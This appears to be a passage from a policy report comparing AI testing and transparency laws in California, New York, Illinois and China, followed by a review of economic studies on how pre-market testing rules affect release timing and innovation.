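Wiener had a good answer on timing, because the science of testing is still immature two years later. But it didn't help a developer that had finished a model but didn't know whether its tests were good enough. Although SB 1047 didn't require a licence, a cautious company might have delayed a release until its lawyers were satisfied.

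Newsom objected that the vetoed bill judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, which was not the industry's main complaint. But SB 53 kept the computing threshold and added one based on revenue, which excludes small companies even if their models are dangerous. It dropped the duty of reasonable care and the ban on risky releases. The new law therefore addressed the industry's objection better than the governor's. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the tech industry, which would help explain this.

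After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Lawmakers weakened the verification before they passed SB 53. They removed the independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

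The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still had objections, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted. The groups wanted 60 days to correct mistakes before any fine and a more flexible deadline for incident reports, and they worried about trade secrets. Waiting for permission to release a model was no longer an issue, and their remaining complaints were about the burden of paperwork and enforcement.

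### The first year

The first official figures aren't out yet. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, must publish a yearly summary of them without naming companies. The Department of Technology must also start advising lawmakers each year on whether the law's definitions need updating, taking into account how early developers can find out whether the law applies to them.

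In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a long study of how to put SB 53 into practice. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy while the technology is changing too fast for fixed rules. They treat some basic questions as open, including which companies the law should apply to, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of the people involved have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services, so they know the subject well, but not all of them are disinterested.

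Readers can't easily compare companies from the published documents because the law sets no common tests or format. The Assembly committee had warned that system cards vary so much in detail that some models can look safer than they are. For example, readers can't directly compare the AISI results in the system cards for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

SB 53 still contains vague wording, but much of it now helps developers. A false statement about risk is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer can also choose its own "reasonable schedule" for reporting on internal use. The business groups complained that whistleblower protection depends on a subjective phrase, "specific and substantial danger". That phrase may lead to lawsuits, but a company doesn't have to settle its meaning before launching a model.

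SB 53 could delay a release only through the time a company spends writing the report or running the tests its own framework promises. This delay is probably short for the leading labs. Anthropic told lawmakers in 2025 that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Federal officials imposed the holds on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026, and SB 53 gave California no power to impose similar ones.

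A small delay would be hard to measure because the leading American developers are almost certainly all above the law's thresholds. Very few companies with revenues near $500 million train models with more than 10^26 operations, so it would also be hard to compare those just above that revenue threshold with those just below it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check whether developers' disclosures are true and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A law can avoid delays by requiring very little verification, so fast releases under SB 53 are weak evidence that thorough testing would be just as quick.

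### Outside auditors return

California has since begun to address this weakness. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, citing the governor's office, describes them as the first such standards in the country. The laws don't require developers to be audited, despite the headline. From 2029, anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI laws must register and meet standards of independence, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors can also apply for a voluntary state credential, and using a credentialed auditor may help a developer that is later sued.

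The independence rules could make the shortage of testers worse. Auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work, take on an audit when a business interest would likely impair their objectivity, or assign someone who was responsible for the same matter at the company within the past 12 months. Accenture, for example, promotes Anthropic's products, so it might not qualify to audit Anthropic. The rules are sensible, but they exclude some of the few people with experience while the companies that signed the September accord are also looking for auditors.

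On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to move some of the deadlines up by about a year and asked for recommendations on stricter measures, due by 16 November. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) says these measures include mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside the companies and emergency "kill switches". If California required an audit before each release, developers could face the waiting times that SB 53 has so far avoided. A yearly audit would be much less disruptive, because a late auditor wouldn't have to delay a launch.

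### New York, Illinois and different state rules

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. In that version it differed from SB 53 in ways that would matter to a developer:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
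| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $10 million for a first violation of the transparency rules, $30 million for repeat violations |
| Ban on risky releases | None | Yes, for models that pose certain risks |

Different deadlines add work but don't leave companies uncertain. A company that discovers an incident on 1 March can comply with both laws by reporting it to both states by 4 March. It may have to report before it understands what happened, but SB 53 lets it amend the report later. Companies that sell in Europe already face deadlines of two to 15 days there.

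New York's release ban, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) singled out at the time, is a stronger reason to worry about a patchwork of state laws. A company is unlikely to build a separate model for New York, so if it couldn't tell whether the state would consider a risk acceptable, it might delay the release nationwide.

The state laws enacted so far are more alike. New York enacted the RAISE Act in late 2025, and Illinois followed in mid-2026. All three states require developers to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents, according to KPMG, a consulting firm. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit for large developers. Differing definitions can still cause trouble, because an event may count as an incident in one state but not in another. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that small differences in definitions and scope have often been serious obstacles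 to legislation.

### Whether one national law should replace them

Federal preemption means a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Its supporters argue that frontier models are sold across the country, so the strictest state in effect sets the rule for everyone, including people who can't vote there. Andreessen Horowitz claimed in 2024 that SB 1047 would violate the Constitution by burdening trade between states. OpenAI also wanted regulation left to the federal government and said companies would leave California if SB 1047 passed, according to Fortune (2024). In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a national framework. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines that blueprint provision by provision.

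The usual reply is that Congress hasn't passed a law to replace the state ones. Wiener said in February 2026 that it was "absurd" for Washington to do nothing and tell states to do nothing too. Anthropic also preferred a federal law to a patchwork of state laws, but it supported SB 53 because AI would advance before Washington reached a consensus. A state law can also serve as a trial run for a federal one. The American Enterprise Institute generally favours free markets, but its study *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

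Preemption would reduce uncertainty only if the national law were clear. If Congress replaced three published state laws with something like the unpublished federal framework, developers would know less about the rules than they do now. The national law's content would also affect safety. Wiener thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard, while Americans for Responsible Innovation considers it too weak. If Congress copied SB 53 and overrode the other state laws, Illinois would lose its audit requirement.

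A proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws failed in 2025, and on 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that discouraged state regulation and called for a uniform national policy. The order can't repeal state laws by itself, but the Justice Department has a task force that can challenge them in court, and Moses says California's are among its targets. Developers therefore have to prepare for state duties that a judge or Congress might later cancel.

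SB 53 was still in force in November 2026. Under its terms, federal rules override it wherever the two conflict. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. Developers could then follow one reporting rule instead of two, without Congress having to override the rest of the state's law.

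## China: a published test that services must pass before launch

Since 2023, companies in China have needed the internet regulator's acceptance before launching a public AI service. The government publishes the size of the test and the pass marks. Chinese developers still released new models rapidly in 2025 and 2026, which suggests that compulsory testing does not always slow releases. This is limited evidence, because the test mostly concerns forbidden content and developers seldom have to repeat it for a new version.

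### Which services have to file

The requirement comes from the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued in July 2023. The measures apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They don't cover research or tools that only a company's own staff use. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a safety assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice this includes all the usual public chatbots and image generators, according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which is based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024.

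A company that offers its own model has to file it, but one whose app only calls a model that someone else has filed needs a simpler registration with the local regulator.

Some companies still can't tell which procedure applies to them. The measures don't define "the public", so lawyers disagree about how to treat services sold only to businesses, according to *外资企业大模型落地中国* by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗* notes that there is also no numerical rule for how much a company can retrain a filed model before it has to file the result as its own.

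### How the review works

The city of Guangzhou's official filing guide describes a review at two levels:

1. The company gets a form from the provincial office of the regulator.
2. It assesses its own model and prepares the documents, which include a safety report, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It gives the provincial office test accounts, some with its extra content filters switched on and some without them.
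4. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If it isn't satisfied, the company changes the documents or the model and submits them again.
5. The national regulator reviews both again. It then issues a filing number or makes the company start over.

The guide gives no deadline for any of these steps, so a company can't work out a launch date from it.

Scholars disagree about whether filing is a registration or a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, citing lawyers, writes that many firms merely register their assessments. Matt Sheehan, another specialist in Chinese AI policy, argues that regulators don't accept a filing until they are satisfied with the model, which makes it more like a licence. The lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise mostly support Sheehan. They described repeated rounds of testing and retraining, under procedures that kept changing. One said a company can't really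 fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again.

### What the published test requires

China's cybersecurity standards committee, SAC/TC260, published the first final version of the test in February 2024 as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), in 2025, and it took effect on 1 November that year. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped draft the 2025 standard.

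Both versions list 31 risks. Eight fall under "socialist core values", including calls to overthrow the socialist system. Nine concern discrimination. The rest include copyright infringement, privacy violations and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

The company writes its own questions, in three banks that it should update at least once a month:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
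|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |

The largest question bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 for each of the other 14. That comes to 17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130 questions, and the company can distribute the remaining 870 of the 2,000 as it likes. People check one sample of 1,000 answers, and software checks another. Both samples have to reach 90%.

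The third bank keeps companies from passing with a model that refuses anything sensitive. It has to include harmless questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as about gender, age and health.

The standard also covers training data. A company must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. It must then check at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% of them must be free of such content.

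The limits on refusals carry less formal weight than the 90% rule. In the 2025 version, the 90% rule is in the main text, while the refusal limits are in an appendix "for reference".

### A worked example: failing by refusing too much

Suppose a developer tests its model with the smallest samples the standard allows.

- In both samples of 1,000 answers, 930 are clean. The rate is 93%, and the model passes.
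- It refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse. The rate is 96%, and the model passes.
- It refuses 18 of the 300 questions it should answer. The rate is 6%, and the model fails.

Under the 2025 appendix, missing a single threshold makes the model's outputs non-compliant, so the developer has to reduce the wrong refusals from 18 to 15. If it loosens the model's filters to do so, the model may also answer some questions it should refuse. It can answer only three more of those, because the minimum is 285 refusals out of 300.

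Engineers can work towards a target like this before they submit anything, which isn't possible with the unpublished American framework. They still have to allow for chance, since a model that wrongly refuses 4% of harmless questions on average would exceed the limit in about 15% of samples of 300 questions.

Passing its own test doesn't guarantee a company approval, because the regulator then runs its own tests. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a Wall Street Journal report of July 2024 that the regulator required companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions, 10 to 35 times the published minimum. Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations* quotes an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou as saying, "We failed the first time; the reason was not very clear." The company passed on its second attempt, after months.

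China publishes the pass marks but keeps some discretion over the result. The Guangzhou guide includes neither the deadline nor the appeal that De Mooy wants from the American government.

### How many services have filed

Companies had filed 64 services by December 2023 (Cui, 2025, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*). MLex reports the figures for 2024 in *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) and for 2025 in *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Mondaq gives the total for April 2026, and the latest total is in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

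| Period | New filings | Average per month | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | | 64 |
| 2024 | 238 | 20 | 302 |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 | 748 |
| January to April 2026 | 120 | 30 | 868 |
| May to October 2026 | 377 | 63 | 1,245 |

Another 955 apps that use filed models had registered by the end of October 2026.

The monthly rate doubled after April 2026. Regulators may have become faster, but they had also just begun a campaign against unfiled models (HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息*), which probably pushed more companies to apply. The regulator publishes only successful filings, so the totals can't show how many launches the system prevented.

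### How long filing takes, and what it costs

Filing typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. In February 2026 officials in Beijing said they had cut the average from four months to two by guiding applicants individually (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). If that is right, much of the earlier delay came from applicants' uncertainty about what the regulator wanted, since the published test hadn't become easier. But the officials were reporting their own success, and they may also have added staff.

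A shortage of reviewers has probably contributed too. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the regulator was struggling to keep up with the number of filings and was considering limiting full reviews to riskier models.

Small firms must meet the same requirements as Alibaba. For ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, a writer posed as a student startup and asked online vendors to handle the filing. The vendors quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000). One promised to write the documents in 15 working days and expected the review to take about four months. A startup whose application failed might have to start again and wait up to a year in total.

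For a firm with little money, the months of waiting are probably worse than the fee. Some cities give firms subsidies for filed models, and these can exceed the cost of filing, but many firms don't qualify. A startup can avoid most of the burden by building on a model that someone else has filed, because it can then register instead of filing, and registration doesn't require a safety assessment report.

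Apple may have waited longest. It completed the filing for Apple Intelligence on 8 July 2026, according to UDN's *陸版蘋果AI上線 快了*. etnet's *蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號，包括Apple智能、通義萬相、通義千問* (2026) lists a filing number containing the digits 20250616. If those digits are the application date, the review took almost 13 months. But the regulator announced Apple's filing together with those of six other phone makers, including Huawei and Xiaomi, so Apple may have been waiting for a new procedure for phones rather than for its test results.

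### Fast releases under a slow procedure

In July 2024 Western newspapers reported that content reviews were holding back Chinese AI. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) suggested that political control could matter more to the AI race than American chip restrictions. Six months later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that surprised the industry and was much cheaper to train than its American rivals. DeepSeek released new versions of its models in March, May, August, September and December 2025. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and had reached K2.7 by June 2026.

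Many people use these models. Zhang and Chen (2026) report in *Agent驱动全球模型厂MaaS收入爆发，国产模型各有优势* that by 7 April 2026, Chinese models had been ahead of American ones for five weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. In July an official said that people around the world had downloaded Chinese open-source models more than 10 billion times (Global Times, *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion*, 2026).

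Developers generally file a family of models once, so DeepSeek didn't have to wait two to five months before each release. With that wait, it couldn't have released models as often as it did. ChinaTalk notes that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry and that most later versions never appear in the records. After an important update, the standard requires only that the company repeat its own assessment. The Chinese record therefore shows that developers can release quickly after passing a compulsory test once, but it doesn't show what would happen under a law that required a test before each frontier release.

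Open-weight releases may avoid the test. The measures cover services for the public in mainland China, so a developer can apparently publish an open-weight model while its own chatbot is still under review. But a Chinese company that offers an unfiled open-weight model to the public must file it. Bit Wise also suggested that some companies might launch abroad while waiting for a result at home.

The government has also begun to use export controls on open-weight releases. In October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, and state media reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered their open-source releases and overseas licences (UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*). These controls are meant to keep sensitive technology in the country, not to establish whether a model is safe.

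The fast pace also has causes unrelated to testing. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes how the state mobilised ministries, universities and companies, while private investors supplied much of the money. Zhang and Chen credit efficient model designs and prices close to cost for the models' popularity. All Chinese developers work under the same filing system, so nobody can say how fast they would have moved without it.

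### The argument from Chinese competition

A new Chinese chatbot usually waits at least two months for the regulator, longer than the 30 days the American order gives the government before partners get access. David Sacks says that China won't adopt the same constraints as the United States, but he is wrong if he means that Chinese companies can launch what they like.

His argument is stronger about the kind of constraint each country imposes. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese rules rarely deal with severe risks such as help with biological weapons. A law that made American companies test for hacking and biological risks before every release would require work that the Chinese government doesn't ask of its developers. A delay also hurts a Chinese developer less at home, because its domestic rivals go through the same review and American companies can't easily offer their models to the public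 there.

How much of their lead American companies would lose depends on whether they could keep developing during a review. Amodei puts their lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. Suppose it is six months and the government holds every American model for 30 days. If developers keep working during the review, each model arrives 30 days late, and the lead falls to about five months and stays there. If each review also halts development, a company that releases four models a year loses 120 days a year, and its lead is gone after 18 months. Letting developers use a model internally during the review therefore matters more to the race with China than keeping the review short.

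### Moves towards testing for severe risks

The 2024 standard told companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help to create biological or chemical weapons, but set no test for any of these risks, and none of them is among the 31 listed in the 2025 standard. Some developers test for dangerous capabilities anyway. Zhipu, for example, has said it uses the technology company NetEase for such tests before release.

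In 2026 Chinese officials moved towards broader oversight. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that China had amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to add an article on AI that stresses risk monitoring and assessment. In July 2026 the national planning agency said it would speed up work on a general AI law, according to that month's digest from the law firm Merits & Tree.

The police have criticised the narrow focus on content most directly. On 6 December the Ministry of Public Security reported on its inspections of filed and registered AI services. More than 60% of the inspected companies had problems with their training data, and more than 200 services hadn't put required cybersecurity protections in place (Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*). The ministry wrote that filing is an entry procedure, not proof of safety, and that most operators still focus on making models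 say fewer wrong things. It told companies to detect high-risk requests and fix security flaws before launch, according to ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026). The flaws it described mainly let attackers steal data or misuse a service. China does not yet appear to require any developer to test how well a model can hack or help build a weapon.

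## Studies that measured how testing rules affect innovation

None of the cases so far lets researchers compare developers who faced a testing rule with similar developers who didn't. They have come closer with medical devices and drugs, which American companies have for decades had to test before selling. Economists have also studied labour law, technical standards and privacy law. There is little direct evidence on AI, and the main experiment recorded only what managers said they would do.

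### The first medical device of its kind

Companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell high-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers, in the United States. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, studied whether this process helps or hurts the first company to enter a new market. Her data covered 847 FDA-approved devices that companies submitted between 1977 and 2007.

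The FDA sorts devices into narrow product codes by design and use. Stern compared the first device in each code with the next one submitted after the FDA had approved the first. She adjusted for the year, the medical specialty, the company's experience with the FDA and whether the device got a faster review.

Stern found that the first device of its kind spent 34% longer in review than later ones, or 7.2 months. Drugs showed the opposite pattern, with approval taking about 2% longer for each later entrant. Stern thinks the difference comes from how clear the requirements are. Drug trials normally go through three standard phases, while device trials vary so much that the FDA often can't say beforehand what evidence it will accept. In 2002, the device company Acorn Cardiovascular believed it was close to approval, but the FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and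 cost $30 million.

Unfamiliar technology could also explain the delay, so Stern looked for devices that the FDA's reviewers already knew but had filed under new codes. For example, the FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator in 1984, and from 1997 it put some redesigned ones under new codes. Among heart devices, the first in a new code took 5.3 to 7.2 months longer, even after she accounted for whether the FDA already knew that type of device. Being the first device of its type made no clear difference.

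Stern's evidence that new technology doesn't slow a review is weak. The margin of error on the estimate is about 11 months either way, so unfamiliar technology could still cause a long delay. The evidence that a new administrative category slows a review is stronger.

She estimates that the 7.2 months cost a company about 8% of a device's lifetime revenue. This estimate is rough because she assumes that every device earns revenue on the same schedule as the devices of one large manufacturer, Medtronic. Depending on the definition, small private firms made up 7% to 17% of first entrants in heart devices and 14% to 23% of later entrants. The difference is borderline statistically significant, but it fits the complaint that a slow first review is hardest on firms with little money.

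Among the American AI reviews of 2026, Astra's limited release was likewise shorter than that of GPT-5.6 before it, but two models prove little.

### What published guidelines changed

Stern's most useful result for the AI dispute comes from comparing applications for heart devices before and after each of four FDA guidance documents. These documents set out what an application for a certain kind of device should contain and how reviewers will judge it.

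| Device | Guidance published | Average approval time before | Average approval time after | Devices in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | March 2008 | 15.4 months | 8.8 months | 9 |
| Other stents | April 2010 | 13.5 months | 8.0 months | 42 |
| Heart valves | January 2010 | 11.8 months | 9.0 months | 6 |
| Catheters for treating heart rhythm | August 2008 | 14.3 months | 9.4 months | 7 |

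The FDA may have chosen to issue guidance for popular devices that were becoming quicker to review anyway, so Stern matched each device that got guidance with two similar heart devices that never did. In this comparison, guidance cut approval times by 6.1 months, or 41%. Her simpler before-and-after estimates were larger, at 8.4 to 10.1 months.

Only 15 of the 64 approvals came after the guidance, so a few unusual devices could change the result a lot. The result may also be biased because every application in the "after" group dates from 2008 or later. Stern left applications after 2007 out of her main analysis because only the fastest of them would already have an approval date. Matching by year of submission should remove some of this bias, but perhaps not all. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the published version of the study, repeats the 34% figure and reports that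 guidelines "meaningfully reduced" approval times, but its summary gives no percentage for that reduction.

Even if the true reduction is half as large, this is the best available evidence that unclear rules cause delay on their own, because the FDA could still reject a device and companies still had to run trials. The shorter filing times that Beijing officials credit to individual guidance support the same conclusion.

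A 41% cut would save much less time in AI. It would take about 12 days off a review that would otherwise last the full 30 days allowed by the June order. It would save no time if the testers needed all 30 days for testing.

Guidance also comes too late to help the first applicant. Companies first submitted drug-eluting stents in 2002, and the FDA published its guidance six years later, after five applications and four approvals. The AI industry would reach five reviews much sooner, since a few companies each release a new flagship model every two or three months. But a hacking benchmark may be out of date within a year, whereas a stent guideline can stay useful for several. The finding therefore applies best to guidance on procedure: which documents to send, what access testers need and how reviewers will weigh the results.

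### Drug reviews with deadlines and more reviewers

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

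This simply compares two years, with no control group of drugs exempt from the law. Reviews might have become faster anyway, since studies Stern cites found that the FDA responds to pressure from cancer and AIDS organisations. The law also introduced the deadlines and the reviewers together, so the figures can't be used to separate their effects.

If policymakers copied only the law's deadline for AI, the testing agency could meet it by testing less. The June order set a 30-day window but no fee to pay for testers, and CAISI's budget is small.

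Carpenter and colleagues (2008) examined in the *New England Journal of Medicine* whether the timing of a drug's approval relative to the FDA's deadline was related to later safety problems. KFF Health News reports that drugs the FDA approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have safety problems than drugs that got more time and scrutiny.

One explanation is that reviewers near a deadline approve drugs they still have doubts about. Another is that easy cases finish early, leaving the difficult ones near the deadline. Drugs that got more time were presumably no easier to judge, so the comparison with them counts somewhat against the second explanation. But the FDA didn't choose at random which drugs to hold past the deadline. It may have held the ones whose problems it could see and knew how to resolve.

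The finding doesn't show that deadlines do more harm than good. A fair judgement would have to weigh the extra safety problems against the benefit to patients of getting an effective drug 14 months sooner.

### The same problem in a 30-day AI review

An AI tester near day 30 has fewer options than an FDA reviewer near a deadline. The FDA can reject a drug or ask the company for more data. The June order gives the government no power to refuse a release, so when the 30 days run out, officials either let the model go to the trusted partners or pressure the company informally, as they did with OpenAI in June.

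A deadline also changes what a shortage of testers does. Suppose that a full review takes 200 working days of staff time and that the government has 20 testers. In the 21 working days of the window they can supply 420 days of work, enough for two full reviews. If four companies submit models in the same week, there are three possible outcomes:

- Without a deadline, two models get a full review at once and the other two wait about four weeks for theirs.
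- With a deadline and the same 20 testers, all four models are out on time, but each gets 105 days of work, about half a review.
- With a deadline and 40 testers, all four get a full review on time.

A dangerous model is most likely to be released under the second outcome, even though that outcome looks best in statistics on release dates.

The government could allow a fixed extension, say 14 days, if testers explain in writing what they still need to check. If one review in five needed it, the average delay would rise by only 2.8 days. The effective delay could be longer, because a firm that loses heavily by missing an announced date might plan every release for day 44, when an extended review would end. Strict conditions for an extension would reduce this problem.

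It would also help to record whether each review ended because testers had finished or because time had run out. The drug study suggests that officials should watch models more closely after release if time ran out during their review. The government doesn't say whether it keeps such a record. With perhaps a dozen reviews a year, it would take a long time to find out whether AI models show the same pattern as drugs.

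Mistakes are easier to correct with AI models that run on a company's own computers than with drugs, because a patient can't undo having taken a harmful drug. The company can switch the model off, or add a safeguard as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A short deadline is therefore more acceptable for these models than for open-weight ones.

### When standards work better than regulation

Some opponents of testing laws would accept technical standards instead. *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets* (Blind, Petersen and Riillo, 2017) compares standards with regulation using a large survey of innovation in German companies. It measures innovation efficiency, roughly how much innovation a company gets for its effort.

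Blind and colleagues found that in settled markets, companies were more efficient under regulation and less efficient under formal standards. In highly uncertain markets, they found the reverse. They had expected such a difference on theoretical grounds, because regulators may know less than the companies they regulate and companies may capture the rule-making process.

The frontier AI market is highly uncertain, so the result favours voluntary standards, such as AEF-1 or the jailbreak scale that Anthropic is drafting, over detailed law. The evidence is weaker than Stern's, though, because companies that face a lot of regulation differ from others in other ways, and a survey can't fully separate the effects. The study also looked at uncertainty about the market, whereas AI companies complain about uncertainty over the rule itself, which is a different problem.

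*Standards and Innovation* (2025), an evidence review by the Innovation and Research Caucus, concludes that standards reduce uncertainty and help companies make gradual improvements in mature industries, but may hold back radical innovation in volatile markets by tying an industry to one technical path. An AI testing standard could do this if, for instance, it were written as though every model were a chatbot that answers one request at a time. A standard that specifies how to report a test, but not which test to run, carries less of that risk.

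### Evidence that regulation reduces innovation

French companies take on many extra duties when they reach 50 employees, such as setting up a health and safety committee and a works council with its own budget. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) used this threshold to measure how regulation affects innovation, relying mainly on patents as evidence.

Aghion and colleagues found that the share of innovative companies drops sharply just below 50 employees. They then looked at how companies responded to growing demand in their export markets, which normally leads to more innovation. Innovation increased much less at companies just below the threshold than at others, apparently because these companies didn't want to grow past it. The researchers used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules that start at 50 employees work like a 2.6%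 tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%. That would lower annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%.

The drop near the threshold is visible in the data, but the 5.7% estimate depends on the model. The rules are also labour laws that impose a permanent cost on growing companies, not product-testing requirements. A company near 50 employees can avoid that cost by staying small, but a frontier developer can't stay below a capability threshold and keep building frontier models. The revenue from passing California's $500 million threshold also far exceeds the cost of the paperwork. The warning applies better to a smaller lab whose next model would be its first to need a review.

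The lost patents were almost all for incremental improvements. Aghion and colleagues think that a company willing to cross the threshold will do so for a major innovation. If AI works the same way, the public would lose more minor updates than major models under a testing rule. But they also cite a study by Griffith and Macartney (2014) that compared job protection laws across countries and found that they reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation.

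Evidence from medical devices is more directly relevant. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied occasions when the FDA relaxed its rules for some types of device but not others. Compared with the other types, those with relaxed rules had more and better new technologies, more new companies, and lower prices for the procedures that used the devices. Innovation increased most among small and inexperienced firms.

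Comparing device types whose rules were relaxed with other device types is a stronger design than comparing two years, because the other types show what would have happened without the change. The main limit is that the FDA presumably relaxed the rules where it thought the danger was smallest. The result is therefore a good argument for exempting AI models that are no more capable than ones already on sale, but weaker evidence about the most dangerous models, which are the ones governments want to test.

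Companies have complained for years that slow approvals under the EU's medical device regulation reduce innovation. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of the field, says that until recently this claim rested largely on companies' own reports. A mathematical model from 2026 now supports it. A patent runs from the day of filing, so a longer review leaves less time to sell a protected product. The model predicts that giving makers of the riskiest devices up to three years of extra protection would raise development effort for the European market by about 13%. AI developers depend less on patents than on being a few months ahead, so extra patent time wouldn't compensate them for a slow review.

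### Managers who read about AI regulation

The most direct experiment on AI rules tested companies that use AI. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, surveyed 1,245 American managers in August 2019. All worked in health care, transport or retail, at businesses with at least 50 employees. The researchers randomly gave each manager one of five short texts:

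1. a general text about AI, with no mention of regulation (the control group);
2. a proposed general AI law, the Algorithmic Accountability Act;
3. the plans of the agency that regulates the manager's own industry;
4. existing laws that already apply to AI, such as those on negligence and discrimination;
5. California's new privacy law.

The managers then said how many of their business processes would use AI in the following year, from none to ten or more. The average was 3.4. Reading about the general AI law lowered the average by 0.55, or about 16%. Reading about the agency's plans had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

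The experiment doesn't establish that specific rules are harmless and vague ones harmful. The transport managers in the third group read that their regulator wanted to remove barriers and issue voluntary guidance, so some of the "specific regulation" was hardly regulation. A significant result for one text and a non-significant result for another also don't show that the effects of the two texts reliably differ.

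The reminder about existing law discouraged managers at least as much as the proposed law did, even though their legal position hadn't changed. Lee and colleagues think the managers were unsure how existing laws apply to AI. If so, companies still face uncertainty when a government declines to pass an AI law, because courts can apply the laws that already exist.

Regulation had a clearer effect on how managers would divide their spending than on how much they would spend. Managers who read about the general law moved 3 percentage points of their AI budget into planning a strategy, mostly from training staff and buying AI products. Health care managers became more likely to say they would file AI patents, and retail managers became less likely. Planned AI use fell more at small companies.

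The managers spent about seven minutes answering and risked no money, and many may have changed their minds once they saw what a rule required. They were also customers for AI, not developers, so for frontier models the experiment is mainly evidence about whether businesses would buy them. *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) is a later version of the work, but its answers date from 2019, before most businesses had used anything like today's models.

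### Investment, and a model of AI safety spending

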